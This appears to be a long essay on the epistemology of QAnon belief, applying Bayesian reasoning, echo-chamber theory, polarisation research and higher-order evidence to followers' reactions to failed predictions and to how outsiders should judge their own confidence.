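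Leon Festinger listed five conditions under which believers become more fervent after a prediction fails. They must hold the belief with deep conviction, have done something for it that is hard to undo, and have support from other believers. The belief must also be specific enough for events to refute it, and the believers must recognise that events have refuted it. QAnon's followers often don't meet the last condition, because they have an excuse ready before they have to admit that anything failed.

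Kelly and Gulyas could both be right, since they are talking about different beliefs. Belief in the flood prophecy ended quickly, but the belief that aliens send messages to mediums survived. Martin and Laughead had held that belief before the prophecy, and it didn't depend on the flood. Many QAnon followers likewise suspected that there was a ring of powerful child abusers before they had heard of Q. Q's failed dates give them little reason to doubt that suspicion, so they may keep it even if they lose faith in the dates.

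### Turning on Trump

In June 2026 the Trump administration used QAnon themes to promote quantum computing, which started a public quarrel over the movement's failed predictions. One Pentagon account changed the QAnon motto, "Where we go one, we go all", to "Where we go one, we go quantum". Sommer reports that the QAnon promoter Liz Crokin replied, "We're done being treated like shit!" She complained that believers' lives had been destroyed while Trump did nothing.

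Prominent followers were already angry that Trump had tried to block the release of government files on Jeffrey Epstein and had not arrested members of the "deep state", the officials they believe secretly run the government. The former congresswoman Marjorie Taylor Greene dismissed the posts as "Q-slop" meant to win believers back, and recalled that Trump's 2020 campaign had banned QAnon clothes and signs from rallies. A promoter once known as "QAnon John" said his own gear had been banned, and called Trump's remaining supporters in the movement "deceived loyalists".

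The Daily Beast's *QAnon Faithful Turn on Trump Over White House Slogan Blitz* adds that Bobby Levy, a White House official who had joined in with the slogans, wrote in 2021 that "Q people are never to be taken serious". The article draws heavily on Sommer's reporting, so it is not an independent source for the backlash.

A few angry promoters may not represent most followers. Greene is especially weak evidence, because she told Congress in 2021 that she no longer believed in QAnon. In October 2026, posters on Free Republic were still titling their discussions "Trust Trump's Plan".

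Whether someone who turns on Trump has abandoned QAnon depends on what she still believes. If she concludes that Trump was never fighting a cabal, she has given up one of QAnon's defining claims. But she may still believe in the cabal and decide that Trump betrayed the cause or belonged to the cabal all along. Either belief repairs the larger theory by explaining why the predicted arrests never happened.

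Suppose a follower starts with the credences below and thinks that if Trump were fighting a real cabal, there would have been only a one-in-six chance of no arrests by now.

| Possibility | Credence before | Chance of no arrests | Credence after |
|---|---|---|---|
| The cabal is real and Trump is fighting it | 0.6 | 1/6 | 0.2 |
| The cabal is real and Trump is not fighting it | 0.2 | 1 | 0.4 |
| There is no cabal | 0.2 | 1 | 0.4 |

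She is right to become much more confident that Trump is not fighting a cabal. Her credence in a betrayal has doubled, and so has her credence that there is no cabal, because the missing arrests fit both equally well. She may feel as if she has discovered a betrayal, but her total credence in the cabal should fall from 0.8 to 0.6.

It should probably fall further, because she learned much of what she believes about the cabal from Q, who claimed to be working with Trump. If Trump had no plan, Q was either lying or badly misinformed, and she needs some other reason to believe what she read in the drops. "QAnon John" appears to have seen part of this, since he called the June posts "Q propaganda", but his reported remarks don't show whether he has also stopped believing in the cabal.

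The betrayal story could still pass Lakatos's test if it led to a risky prediction that came true. A follower might predict that the unreleased Epstein files describe a single organised ring that Trump is protecting. If the files came out and described no such ring, she could count that against her theory, or she could decide that somebody had removed the important pages.

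## Trust in sources and the information environment

If the government released every remaining Epstein file tomorrow, hardly anyone could check that the set was complete. Readers would have to believe either the officials who released it or the commentators who said that pages were missing. Similarly, most people know that penguins live in Antarctica only because someone told them. Nearly everything people know about distant events comes from such testimony, whether in conversation, in a newspaper or in a Q drop.

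*Rational Fundamentalism* describes a "paradox of knowledge" in which the more people know collectively, the less each of them knows individually. Laypeople depend on specialists whose competence they can't judge directly. Even someone as able as Jason Gelinas had to decide whom to believe about a secret military tribunal, and programming skill doesn't help much with that decision.

### Sensible deference to bad sources

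Levy argues in *Bad Beliefs* that people who reject expert consensus are usually responding rationally to the evidence they have. Since they can't assess most evidence themselves, they judge a source by whether it has been right before, has relevant expertise, has most people's agreement, and seems to mean them well. These are good criteria, but a bad source can appear to meet them, for example by presenting impressive credentials from an industry-funded institute. Levy calls an environment full of such imitations polluted. The psychologist Dunning argued in 2026 that AI may make this worse because it can easily supply convincing details for any belief, though this is a prediction and not a finding.

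Levy's main example is climate change. Many American conservatives see universities as left-wing, so they doubt academics' goodwill and defer to commentators who share their values. If those commentators call climate change a hoax, their listeners acquire a false belief in much the same way as other people acquire a true one. Better-educated Republicans are more likely to reject climate science, and Levy thinks this is because they know more about whom their side trusts. Motivated reasoning could produce the same pattern, so the pattern doesn't show which explanation is right.

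QAnon fits Levy's account less well, and he suspects that many of its followers are playing rather than believing. But sincere followers saw something like each of the signs he lists. Q claimed a real security clearance, and matches between Q's posts and the news looked like a track record of accuracy. Thousands of other followers agreed, and Q disliked the same people they did.

In *The Crippled Epistemology of Extremism* (2002), the political scientist Russell Hardin offered a related explanation, which he called "crippled epistemology". Bend Bulletin's *Politics' 'crippled epistemology'* (2012) summarises his view that many extremists are not stupid, insane or badly educated, but get their information from a few sources that all support what they already think. This probably describes an isolated terrorist cell better than it describes QAnon. Q's followers constantly read mainstream news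 to find matches for the drops, but they didn't believe what it said about Q.

### Missing voices and distrusted ones

In *Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles*, Nguyen separates two problems that people often confuse. In an epistemic bubble, people don't hear from relevant sources, perhaps only because they get their news from friends with similar tastes. In an echo chamber, people may hear from outside sources regularly, but other members have taught them to distrust anyone who doesn't share the group's core beliefs, which include reasons for that distrust.

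The distinction between bubbles and echo chambers affects what counts as evidence. Several researchers have concluded that worries about echo chambers are overblown, because liberals and conservatives visit many of the same news sites. As Nguyen points out, this is evidence only against bubbles, since a person can read a newspaper every day and believe none of it. *Modeling the Movement of Beliefs* (2025) notes that researchers have defined both terms in so many ways that their findings sometimes cannot be compared.

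Pizzagate believers reacted to contrary evidence like members of an echo chamber. When the gunman at Comet Ping Pong found no captive children and said so, members of an online forum devoted to the theory decided he was a paid actor. They already believed the conspirators controlled the press and staged events to discredit the right, so they took his report as further evidence of the plot.

The philosopher Endre Begby uses the term "evidential preemption" for cases where a leader tells followers in advance that outsiders will deny the group's beliefs. The denials then don't surprise followers, and the leader gains some credibility for having predicted them. Q did this by telling followers that the press attacked the movement because it was a threat.

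Members of an echo chamber can also misjudge how many independent sources they have. Suppose five people each give testimony with a likelihood ratio of 5. If their testimonies are independent, the combined ratio is 5⁵, or 3,125. If four of them are repeating the first, it is still 5. A follower who hears the same interpretation from hundreds of other followers may treat them as independent when they all got it from one "baker", a follower who interprets Q's posts. She may make the opposite mistake with outsiders, treating the police, the courts and rival newspapers as one source because she thinks the cabal directs them all.

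Nguyen thinks that merely showing evidence to people in an echo chamber will have no effect or strengthen their beliefs. That seems too pessimistic for most conspiracy believers. The AI dialogues of Costello and colleagues lowered belief mainly by presenting facts, and researchers have rarely managed to reproduce the backfire effect. In September 2020 the political scientists David Broockman and Joshua Kalla paid regular Fox News viewers to watch CNN for a month. *Consuming Cross-Cutting Media Causes Learning and Moderates Attitudes* reports that the viewers learned things Fox had barely covered, changed some of their opinions and became more doubtful that Fox would report bad news about Trump. Most of these changes faded after the payments stopped. For these viewers, at least, part of the problem was that they hadn't heard the other side.

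Committed members of a movement may be different. Nguyen discusses Derek Black, whose father groomed him to be a leader of American white nationalism. At college nearly everyone shunned Black, but Matthew Stevenson, a Jewish student, invited him to Shabbat dinners and slowly won his trust. Black then spent years rebuilding his worldview from sources he had once dismissed. One case can't show how often kindness works, but Black had presumably heard the arguments against white nationalism before he met someone he trusted enough to listen to.

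### What a denial is worth

Bayes' rule shows how distrust changes the value of a newspaper's denial. Suppose that a captured press, meaning one that the plotters control, always denies the plot, while a free press reports the truth 90 per cent of the time. Let c be the chance that the press is captured, which may depend on whether the plot is real. Then:

P(denial given plot) = c + (1 − c) × 0.1

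P(denial given no plot) = c + (1 − c) × 0.9

| What the reader thinks of the press | c if the plot is real | c if it is not | Chance of a denial if real | Chance of a denial if not | Evidence against the plot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probably free | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.19 | 0.91 | 4.8 to 1 |
| Probably captured, plot or no plot | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.91 | 0.99 | 1.1 to 1 |
| Probably captured only if the plot is real | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.91 | None |

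A reader who trusts the press should treat its denial as nearly 5 to 1 evidence against the plot. A reader who thinks the plotters would control the press should learn nothing from the denial, because she expects one with probability 0.91 whether or not the plot exists. She need not distrust the press in general. She thinks it is probably free if there is no plot, so she can still rely on the same newspaper for football results.

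But she should also learn nothing if the newspaper reports that the plot is real, because the chance of such a report is 0.09 whether or not there is a plot. A follower who dismisses every denial but treats one apparent admission as proof is applying two different standards.

Repeated denials can strengthen belief in the plot. Suppose that ten separate investigations all deny it, and that a free press errs one time in ten, independently each time. A reader who thinks the press is probably captured if the plot is real, and probably free if it is not, gives ten denials a probability of about 0.9 if the plot is real and 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.41, if it is not. For her, the denials are 2.2 to 1 evidence in the plot's favour. A free press would probably have reported the plot by mistake at least once, so she sees perfect agreement as a sign of control. For the trusting reader, the ten denials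 are about 4 to 1 evidence against the plot. If both readers start with a credence of 0.5, the first ends at 0.69 and the trusting reader at 0.19.

The second reader becomes more confident that there is a plot only if free newspapers often report plots that don't exist. If they never did, ten denials would be certain if there were no plot and have a probability of 0.9 if there were one, so even she should become slightly less confident.

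According to QAnon, the cabal controls the media, so the media would be expected to deny the theory even if it were true. Newspaper denials therefore shouldn't be the main reason for rejecting QAnon, even for people who trust newspapers. The better reason is that the theory was so improbable to begin with. Explaining away the denials keeps them from lowering that probability further, but it doesn't raise it.

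### How people who update correctly can move apart

Jern, Chang and Kemp (2014) show in *Belief polarization is not always irrational* that two people who see the same evidence can rationally become surer of opposite views, depending on what else they believe. Psychologists have often treated such divergence as irrational. Suppose, for example, that Smith and Jones leave an unfinished chess game in a staff room. Alice and Bob both glance at the board, see that white is winning, and reason correctly to opposite conclusions. Alice thinks Smith is playing white, so she concludes that Smith is the stronger player. Bob thinks Smith is playing black, so he concludes that Jones is stronger.

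If people disagree only about the main claim, and agree on how probable the evidence would be if the claim were true and if it were false, the evidence must move them in the same direction. They can move in opposite directions only if they also disagree about something else that affects the evidence. In the chess game that is who has which colour, and in a dispute about QAnon it could be who controls the press.

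Jern and colleagues apply this to a 1979 experiment in which supporters and opponents of the death penalty read two studies, one finding that it deters crime and one finding that it does not. Both groups became more convinced of their original view. Suppose Alice is 80 per cent confident that the death penalty deters crime and 80 per cent confident that most experts think it does not. Suppose too that studies get the right answer 90 per cent of the time if most experts are right, but only half the time if most experts are wrong, because researchers lean towards what they expect to find.

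The probability of two conflicting studies, in the order Alice read them, is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 if the experts are right and 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 if they are wrong. The conflict is therefore evidence that the experts are wrong, which Alice should treat mostly as evidence that the death penalty works. Her credence that it works should rise from 0.8 to about 0.88. Bob has the opposite opinions about both the death penalty and the experts, so his credence should fall from 0.2 to about 0.12.

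These assumptions could explain the 1979 result, but nobody knows whether the participants made them. Jern and colleagues therefore ran an experiment that controlled what people assumed. They told 417 people how common four invented diseases were, then gave them two conflicting test results for a patient. In one version, the correct response was to become surer of the initial diagnosis. When the researchers also asked which test was more likely to be accurate, 43 per cent of people became surer, compared with 22 per cent in a version where the results should have made no difference. When they didn't ask, the most common response was to become less sure. So people can polarise for good reasons, but many don't respond correctly even in a simple case.

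More evidence won't necessarily lead people to agree. *Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting* argues that even ideally rational people's beliefs can diverge while they see the same endless stream of evidence.

*Disagreement, Dogmatism, and Belief Polarization* distinguishes dogmatism from examining unwelcome evidence more closely than welcome evidence. A dogmatist rejects an argument because its conclusion contradicts what he believes. Someone else may distrust the conclusion, look harder at the argument for that reason, and find a real flaw. That flaw is as good a reason to reject the argument as it would be if a neutral person had found it.

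Close scrutiny can also turn up rival explanations. Kelly points out that how far evidence supports a theory depends on which alternatives a person knows about. People tend to search for alternatives only when evidence goes against them, so their own theory usually has fewer rivals. A QAnon follower who scrutinizes sources this selectively could compile a long, accurate list of mistakes by *The New York Times*, but she couldn't tell from it whether the newspaper was less reliable than Q unless she had checked Q just as hard.

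Kevin Dorst, another philosopher, thinks that most attempts to show that polarisation can be rational miss something. Dorst, in *Rational Polarization*, observes that people can often predict which way their own opinions will move. A student who leaves a conservative town for a liberal university may expect to become more liberal. Standard Bayesian reasoning forbids this, because a person's present credence must equal the average of the credences she might have later, weighted by how likely she is to have each:

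P(H) = P(E) × P(H given E) + P(not-E) × P(H given not-E)

The trusting reader illustrates the rule. If she starts at 0.5, she has a 0.55 chance of reading a denial, which would lower her belief to 0.17, and a 0.45 chance of reading a confirmation, which would raise it to 0.9. The weighted average is 0.5, where she started. A woman who expects an evening on a QAnon forum to leave her more convinced breaks this rule. She should either be more convinced already or distrust the forum's effect on her.

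Dorst argues that predictable shifts in belief can still be rational when the evidence is ambiguous, meaning that it isn't obvious how to respond to it. For example, a puzzle might ask whether any English word fits "GA_D_N". Someone who sees "garden" knows the answer is yes. Someone who sees nothing can't tell whether no word fits or she has missed it, so she can't be as confident that the answer is no. Q drops are ambiguous in a similar way. Finding a match with the news feels decisive, while failing to find one might only mean that the reader hasn't looked hard enough. Unlike finding "garden", though, finding such a match settles almost nothing about Q, so Dorst's defence covers much less of what the decoders did.

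### Whether this excuses too much

People can come to false beliefs through sensible trust in bad sources, and Nguyen thinks some of them are blameless. He imagines a teenager whose parents and teachers all belong to an echo chamber. She investigates new sources eagerly, judges them by what she has learned, and ends up further from the truth. But he thinks adults are usually to blame if they have many sources and give most of them up for one that offers comfort. Gelinas and Gilbert had decades of contact with people outside QAnon, so they look more like these adults than like the teenager.

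Distrust is sometimes reasonable. *From Belief Polarization to Echo Chambers* argues that shutting out hostile sources may be a person's best protection where misinformation is systematic. Nguyen says that an opponent of the Nazis in 1930s Germany was right to distrust most of what people said. Real cover-ups also give Americans some grounds for suspicion. But a belief can be unreliable even when the believer's reasons for it seem good to them. *The Rationality of Fundamentalist Belief* concludes that fundamentalist beliefs can be reasonable given the believer's evidence and still be defective, because they come from an environment that doesn't tend to produce true beliefs.

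The defence also fails for QAnon by its own criteria. Levy's signs of a good source include its record, and followers did not need to trust journalists to see that Q's predictions had failed. Someone suspicious enough to doubt a newspaper with named reporters, published corrections and a legal department should have been even more suspicious of an anonymous poster on a message board. Followers went wrong more in whom they trusted than in how much they trusted overall.

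Some evidence suggests that distrust and gullibility both contribute to conspiracy belief. Tanzer, Campbell and colleagues (2024), in *The role of epistemic trust and epistemic disruption in vaccine hesitancy*, surveyed 705 British adults in June 2020. A general tendency to suspect conspiracies correlated at 0.30 with mistrust of what other people say, and at 0.23 with credulity, which they measured with statements such as "I find myself easily persuaded". More credulous people did slightly worse on a test of cognitive reflection (a correlation of −0.12), but mistrust was unrelated to performance on the test. So if mistrust contributes to conspiracy belief, careful thinkers seem as vulnerable to that influence as anyone else.

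### Belief in QAnon and trust in the news

PRRI's polls show a strong link between QAnon belief and the television news people trust most.

| Most trusted television news | Share of adults, 2021 | Believers in that group, 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Far-right outlets such as One America News and Newsmax | 3% | 48% |
| Fox News | 11% | 20% |
| Does not watch television news | 30% | 18% |
| Local news | 13% | 12% |
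| CNN | 10% | 10% |
| Public television | 8% | 8% |
| Broadcast networks (ABC, CBS, NBC) | 17% | 5% |
| MSNBC | 5% | 5% |

In March 2022, PRRI found that 38 per cent of people who trusted far-right outlets most were QAnon believers, compared with 27 per cent of those who trusted Fox News most. The share in the far-right group appears to have fallen since 2021, but this may be chance, because the 2021 survey included only about 170 people from that group.

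People who most trusted far-right television outlets made up only about a tenth of all believers. Although 48 per cent of them believed in QAnon, they were just 3 per cent of adults (0.03 × 0.48 = 1.4 per cent of adults, out of 14 per cent). By the same calculation, people who watched no television news made up nearly four in ten believers. Many of them presumably got their news online.

PRRI reports that people who most trusted far-right outlets were nearly nine times as likely to be QAnon believers as those who most trusted the broadcast networks, after controlling for party, ideology, religion and other traits. The figure comes from a logistic model, which normally gives odds ratios, so it probably compares odds rather than probabilities. The controls account for a fair part of the gap, since the odds ratio is about 18 without them.

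The rest may not be an effect of the broadcasts. People choose channels that suit them, and someone who already believed in the cabal would prefer Newsmax to NBC. After Fox called Arizona for Biden on election night in 2020, some angry viewers moved to Newsmax and One America News, and they probably included many who already believed Q. A deep distrust of institutions could also lead a person both to QAnon and to channels that express that distrust. Broockman and Kalla's experiment shows that changing what people watch can change what they think, but nobody has run such an experiment with QAnon.

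That distrust is common well beyond QAnon believers. In a September 2025 Gallup poll, only 28 per cent of Americans said they trusted newspapers, television and radio a great deal or a fair amount to report the news fully, accurately and fairly, the lowest figure since Gallup began asking in the 1970s. Among Republicans, the figure was 8 per cent. Pew Research Center found the same year that adults under 30 were about as likely to trust information from social media as from national news organisations. Most people who distrust the press don't believe in QAnon, so that distrust can be only part of an explanation.

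### How often platforms lead people to such material

In 2019 a Facebook researcher created an account for a fictional woman, Carol Smith, a conservative mother in North Carolina interested in politics, parenting and Christianity. According to internal documents that NBC News described in 2021, Facebook was recommending QAnon groups to her within two days, although she had shown no interest in conspiracy theories. The test shows that Facebook recommended QAnon to people who weren't looking for it, but because the account was fake, it can't show how many real users accepted such recommendations.

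Research on YouTube suggests that few people wander into extreme material by following recommendations. Annie Chen, Brendan Nyhan and colleagues recorded the browsing of 1,181 American adults in the second half of 2020 for *Subscriptions and External Links Help Drive Resentful Users to Alternative and Extremist YouTube Channels* (2023). About 6 per cent watched anything from an extremist channel, and a handful of people did most of the watching. These viewers usually subscribed to such channels already or arrived through links on other sites. Only about one video view in 5,000 came from someone following a recommendation to a more extreme kind of channel that they didn't subscribe to.

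A rate that low could still matter on a platform with so many viewers. If it applied evenly, a person who watched ten videos a day would take such a step about once every 500 days. YouTube had changed its recommendations in 2019 to show fewer conspiracy videos, so the study may understate their effect on people who found Q in 2018. But Homa Hosseinmardi and colleagues studied more than 300,000 Americans' browsing from 2016 to 2019, mostly before the change, and also found little sign that recommendations were driving people to far-right videos. Neither team looked at QAnon separately.

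Filtering out disagreement may also matter less than people suppose. In *Like-Minded Sources on Facebook Are Prevalent but Not Polarizing* (2023), Nyhan and colleagues cut material from like-minded sources by roughly a third in the feeds of about 23,000 Facebook users for three months around the 2020 election. They found no measurable effect on polarisation or belief in false claims. Three months may be too short to undo years of reading. Facebook had also banned QAnon groups by then, so the experiment can't show how those groups had affected their members.

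An experiment on X, formerly Twitter, suggests why switching off an algorithm might achieve little. *The Political Effects of X's Feed Algorithm* (2026) reports on nearly 5,000 American users who spent seven weeks in 2023 with either the platform's algorithmic feed or a chronological one. People who moved from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one became somewhat more conservative on several issues, including the criminal investigations of Trump, but people who moved the other way did not become less conservative. The algorithm had shown users more posts by conservative activists and fewer by traditional news outlets. Some users had started following the activists and kept following them after the algorithm was switched off.

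## Whether other people's errors should lower confidence in one's own reasoning

Jason Gelinas and Valerie Gilbert trusted a bad source and felt sure of what they learned from it. People who have never believed in QAnon also feel sure of many things, and they might wonder if their own feeling of certainty is worth any more. Suppose that Maya, who rejects QAnon, is confident that a new law in her city will lower rents. She reads about Gelinas and Gilbert and reasons as follows:

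1. Some capable people believe QAnon, which is false.
2. Their reasoning feels as sound to them as mine does to me.
3. So the feeling that my reasoning is sound is weak evidence that I am right.
4. So I should be less confident in my conclusions.

Maya can't easily use this argument to doubt that QAnon is false, because that is one of its premises. She could drop that premise and say only that capable people disagree about QAnon, so some of them must be badly wrong while feeling sure. That version also applies to her own rejection of QAnon.

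Some capable people believe QAnon, but probably not many. Their existence shows that ability doesn't guarantee being right, which few people would have disputed.

Nobody can compare two people's feelings directly, but people who gave as much time to QAnon as Gilbert and Gelinas did presumably found their conclusions convincing. False insights may feel a little weaker than true ones on average, but that doesn't help someone who knows only how her own insights feel.

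The third claim doesn't follow from that alone. How strongly a smoke alarm indicates fire depends on how often alarms go off with and without one, so the fact that false alarms happen doesn't show that an alarm is weak evidence. Similarly, if Maya feels sure 90 per cent of the time when she is right and 30 per cent of the time when she is wrong, the feeling has a likelihood ratio of 3. If she feels sure equally often either way, the ratio is 1 and the feeling is no evidence that she is right. She can't learn which case is closer to the truth by looking only at QAnon believers, because people who looked at Q's posts, felt unsure and left are not among them.

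Evidence on overconfidence suggests that feeling confident is a more reliable sign of being right on some kinds of question, such as simple number problems, than on others, such as fuzzy images. It is probably less reliable on questions about rents, because people rarely find out for certain whether they were right.

Maya also has more than a feeling to go on, because she has read studies of similar laws in other cities. But she had to interpret those studies herself, and she now worries about her interpretation.

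### A pilot who may be short of oxygen

Maya's worry rests on higher-order evidence, which is about her reasoning rather than about rents. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Evidence* illustrates it with a common philosophical example. Aisha is flying a small, unpressurised plane and wants to know if she has enough fuel to reach Hawaii. Her gauges and maps support one answer to a degree of 0.99, and she correctly calculates that she has enough. Then she notices that she is at an altitude where pilots risk hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen that impairs reasoning but leaves people feeling clear-headed. Pilots at that altitude get such calculations right only half the time.

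A pilot calculates that she has enough fuel to cross the Pacific, then learns that she is flying high enough for a lack of oxygen to impair her reasoning. Her altitude doesn't affect how much fuel she has, but it would be reckless to head out over the ocean as if she had learned nothing.

Most new evidence doesn't work like this. The philosopher Christensen (2010), in *Higher-Order Evidence*, gives the example of an updated weather forecast, which may make someone less confident that tomorrow will be sunny but doesn't suggest that they reasoned badly before they saw it. Aisha's altitude does suggest that she reasoned badly. It also matters only to her, because a colleague on the ground who looked at the same readings would have no reason to doubt the answer.

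### Whether it is enough to have reasoned correctly

Christensen and another philosopher, Adam Elga, think Aisha should judge her reliability without relying on the calculation she is worried about. Otherwise she could argue that because she has enough fuel and that is the answer she reached, she must be immune to hypoxia. Elga's rule for disagreements is that a person's confidence in being right should equal the probability they would have given, before thinking about the question, to being right if those circumstances arose. The circumstances can include how much coffee each person has had, whether the problem invites a particular mistake, and how absurd the other person's answer seems. In Aisha's case the rule gives 0.5.

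Scoring a large group of such pilots shows what the rule achieves. Let each pilot's penalty be the square of the difference between their credence in their answer and the truth (1 if the answer is right, 0 if it is wrong). If all of them stay 0.99 confident, the average penalty is

0.5 × 0.01² + 0.5 × 0.99² = 0.49

If all the pilots drop to 0.5, the penalty is 0.25. The group does much better, but the pilots who calculated correctly do worse, since their penalty rises from 0.0001 to 0.25. The philosophers Sophie Horowitz and Miriam Schoenfield similarly argue that higher-order evidence predictably leads ideally rational thinkers away from the truth.

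Some philosophers therefore think that a person who reasoned correctly may stay confident. Thomas Kelly tentatively defended this view about disagreement in 2005, but later adopted a more moderate view in which both kinds of evidence count. He also objected that Elga and Christensen make rationality too easy, because someone could get a calculation completely wrong, notice that they might be impaired, lower their confidence to 0.5 and count as perfectly rational. Christensen replies that a person who did every step properly is still more rational than one who made a mistake and then corrected for it.

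Maria Lasonen-Aarnio has a more general argument. Suppose that Aisha's readings logically guarantee that she has enough fuel. She still has those readings after she notices her altitude, so her evidence still guarantees it. If people ought to believe what their evidence guarantees, Aisha ought to stay confident. An exception to this rule for people who have reason to doubt themselves would need a further exception for people who have reason to doubt that they are applying the first one correctly, and so on without end. Lasonen-Aarnio concludes that Aisha should stay confident about the fuel, even while she believes that her evidence probably doesn't support that confidence.

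Horowitz objects that Aisha could then give herself a perfect record. After ten such flights, she could compare her answers with what she believes about the fuel, find that they all match, and conclude that hypoxia never affected her. A QAnon follower who graded her interpretations of the drops against her own beliefs about the plan would also get a perfect score.

Lasonen-Aarnio may be right about what Aisha's evidence supports. But "stay confident if you reasoned correctly" is poor advice for someone who can't tell whether she did, because people who reasoned badly will think it applies to them too. Christensen and Elga's approach is more useful to Maya, who wants to know how sure to be.

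### Beliefs that come from upbringing or luck

Maya might also notice that most of her friends favour the new law, and that she would probably oppose it if she had grown up across town. The philosopher G. A. Cohen had a similar worry. In 1961 he chose to study at Oxford rather than Harvard, mainly because Europe sounded more exciting than Massachusetts. He later realised that philosophers of his generation who studied at Oxford tended to accept the distinction between analytic statements, which are true because of what their words mean (such as "all bachelors are unmarried"), and synthetic statements, whose truth depends on how the world is. Those who studied at Harvard tended to reject it, although both groups knew the same arguments. The fact that Cohen went to Oxford is no reason to think the distinction is sound.

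Ronald Dworkin thought that people with good reasons for a belief could simply count themselves lucky that their upbringing led them to it. Vavova finds this absurd in *Irrelevant Influences* (2016). A person who learns that a hypnotist made them believe that Portland is the capital of Maine should doubt it, however right it seems.

Roger White thinks such cases are worrying only because they involve disagreement. On his view, Cohen should worry because intelligent philosophers at Harvard disagree with him, or would if they existed, and how he came to his belief gives him no further reason to worry. Vavova replies that people can have reason to doubt a belief even when nobody disagrees with it. If a dictator had brainwashed everyone into the same belief, anyone who found out should still worry.

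Her own view is that an irrelevant cause matters only if it gives a person good reason, independent of the disputed belief and the arguments for it, to think they are mistaken. She imagines an experiment in which people read data on whether pets help elderly patients. Afterwards they learn that half of them had first watched a video with hidden cues that made them misread the data. A participant who found the data convincing can't argue that she must have been in the other half because the data really were convincing. The experimenter can't prove that she has never been influenced in this way herself, but she has no particular reason to think she has, so she can stay confident.

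The two universities seemed equally good to Cohen, but they led people to opposite conclusions. Unless the question has no right answer, at least one of them was misleading its students. Cohen had no independent reason to think Harvard was the one doing so, so Vavova thinks he probably should have worried.

The same test gives different results for Maya's two beliefs. She may reject QAnon partly because she and her friends read newspapers. But she has good reason to think newspapers are more reliable than Q, and she can see this without settling whether the cabal exists. Newspapers are usually right about election results and the weather, while Q's checkable predictions about arrests were wrong. On rents, she is closer to Cohen's position if people across town are equally well informed and mostly oppose the law.

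Vavova doesn't say exactly how far confidence should fall, because that depends on the details. In some cases it may not need to fall at all. *On the Practical Significance of Irrelevant Factors* (Yarandi, 2023) describes "gray cases", in which learning about an irrelevant cause of a belief is worrying and can be a good reason to investigate further, but doesn't justify giving up the belief. Maya could investigate by reading the best case against the law.

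### Choosing whom to compare oneself with

To put a number on her confidence, Maya needs an estimate of how often people who reason as she does are right. Suppose she thinks that 80 per cent of them use a method that is right 95 per cent of the time on questions like this, and that the rest use one that is right half the time. Both methods feel the same from the inside, so she can't tell which one she is using. Her confidence should be

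0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.86

She shouldn't then raise her confidence because the studies she read seem so convincing. The 0.86 already measures how often people are right after finding such studies convincing.

In this calculation, learning that some capable people believe QAnon should lower her confidence only if it lowers her estimate of how many people like her use the good method. If that estimate falls from 90 to 80 per cent, her confidence should fall from 0.905 to 0.86, or 4.5 percentage points. If she already knew that capable people sometimes believe very strange things, her confidence shouldn't fall at all.

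The result depends heavily on which people Maya counts as reasoning the way she does. She could belong to all four of the groups below. The percentages are invented.

| Comparison group | Share using the good method | Maya's confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Adults with a firm opinion about the law | 40% | 0.68 |
| Graduates with a firm opinion about it | 60% | 0.77 |
| People who have read some of the research | 80% | 0.86 |
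| People who have read research on both sides | 95% | 0.93 |

People can reasonably compare themselves with a narrower group if its members really are more accurate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Self-Doubt* gives the example of an eyewitness who saw a murder at close range and confidently picks out a man in a line-up. She then learns that eyewitnesses are generally overconfident, especially if they were under stress. If she was calm and the light was good, she could fairly compare herself with calm witnesses in good light. But she would need to know how accurate those witnesses are, and her memory of having been calm could be wrong.

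A QAnon believer would also choose a narrow group. Many followers call themselves researchers, so she might compare herself with people who study original sources and don't simply accept what the press tells them. If she assumed that 95 per cent of such people use the good method, she would get 0.93, the same as Maya's most flattering figure. Her arithmetic would be correct, but she would have no evidence for the 95 per cent.

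Maya and a believer can't fairly estimate a group's reliability from the question they disagree about. PRRI's polls imply that about 93 per cent of graduates don't believe QAnon, but Maya can count those graduates as right only by assuming that QAnon is false. A believer who assumes it is true could use the same polls to conclude that graduates are right only 7 per cent of the time. A fair estimate would have to use questions whose answers they already agree on. They should also describe the group by traits that each would admit the other has. The believer could claim to be careful, for example, but Maya wouldn't have to accept that.

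### The bias blind spot

People tend to see bias more readily in others than in themselves, which makes a comparison group that flatters them look fair. Pronin, Lin and Ross, in *The Bias Blind Spot* (2002), first demonstrated this by describing eight biases to 24 Stanford students. One was the tendency to take credit for success and blame failure on circumstances. On a scale from 1 to 9, the students' mean rating was 5.31 for their own susceptibility and 6.75 for the average American's.

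Stanford students might well be less biased than the average American, so Pronin and colleagues asked 30 other students to compare themselves with their classmates. The gap shrank from 1.44 points to 0.80. There was no gap for shortcomings that people can hardly miss in themselves, such as procrastination and fear of public speaking.

In another experiment, 79 of 91 students rated themselves better than the average Stanford student on traits such as objectivity and selfishness. Pronin and colleagues then told them that most people overrate themselves, and asked how their self-ratings would compare with an accurate outside measure. Only 19 of the 79 said they had rated themselves too favourably. Most of the rest said they had been accurate, and a few said they had been too modest. Some of the 79 really were better than average, but if the 91 were typical of Stanford, at most 45 could have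 been better than the median student, so at least 34 of the 79 had overrated themselves. The 19 who said they had overrated themselves may not have been among those who actually had.

Pronin (2007) attributes the blind spot partly to introspection. People look for bias in their own thoughts and don't find it, because bias mostly operates unconsciously. They also assume that they see things as they are, and conclude that anyone who sees them differently is biased. If this is right, Maya learns very little by searching her thoughts for signs of bias about rents and finding none.

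Reasoning ability doesn't seem to help people recognise their own biases. Richard West, Russell Meserve and Keith Stanovich reported in 2012 that people who scored higher on several measures of reasoning had, if anything, slightly larger blind spots. The LessWrong post *The New Yorker article on cognitive biases* points out that the journalist Jonah Lehrer misread this study as showing that clever people are more biased. West and colleagues themselves noted that abler people are less prone to most biases.

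Later studies have also found the blind spot. *Agency and self-other asymmetries in perceived bias and shortcomings* (Chandrashekar, Yeung and colleagues, 2021) repeated two of the original experiments with 969 people in total. Participants thought they were less biased than others, but unlike the Stanford students, they also thought they had fewer ordinary shortcomings such as procrastination. The gap between their ratings of themselves and others was smaller for shortcomings than for biases, as Pronin's explanation predicts.

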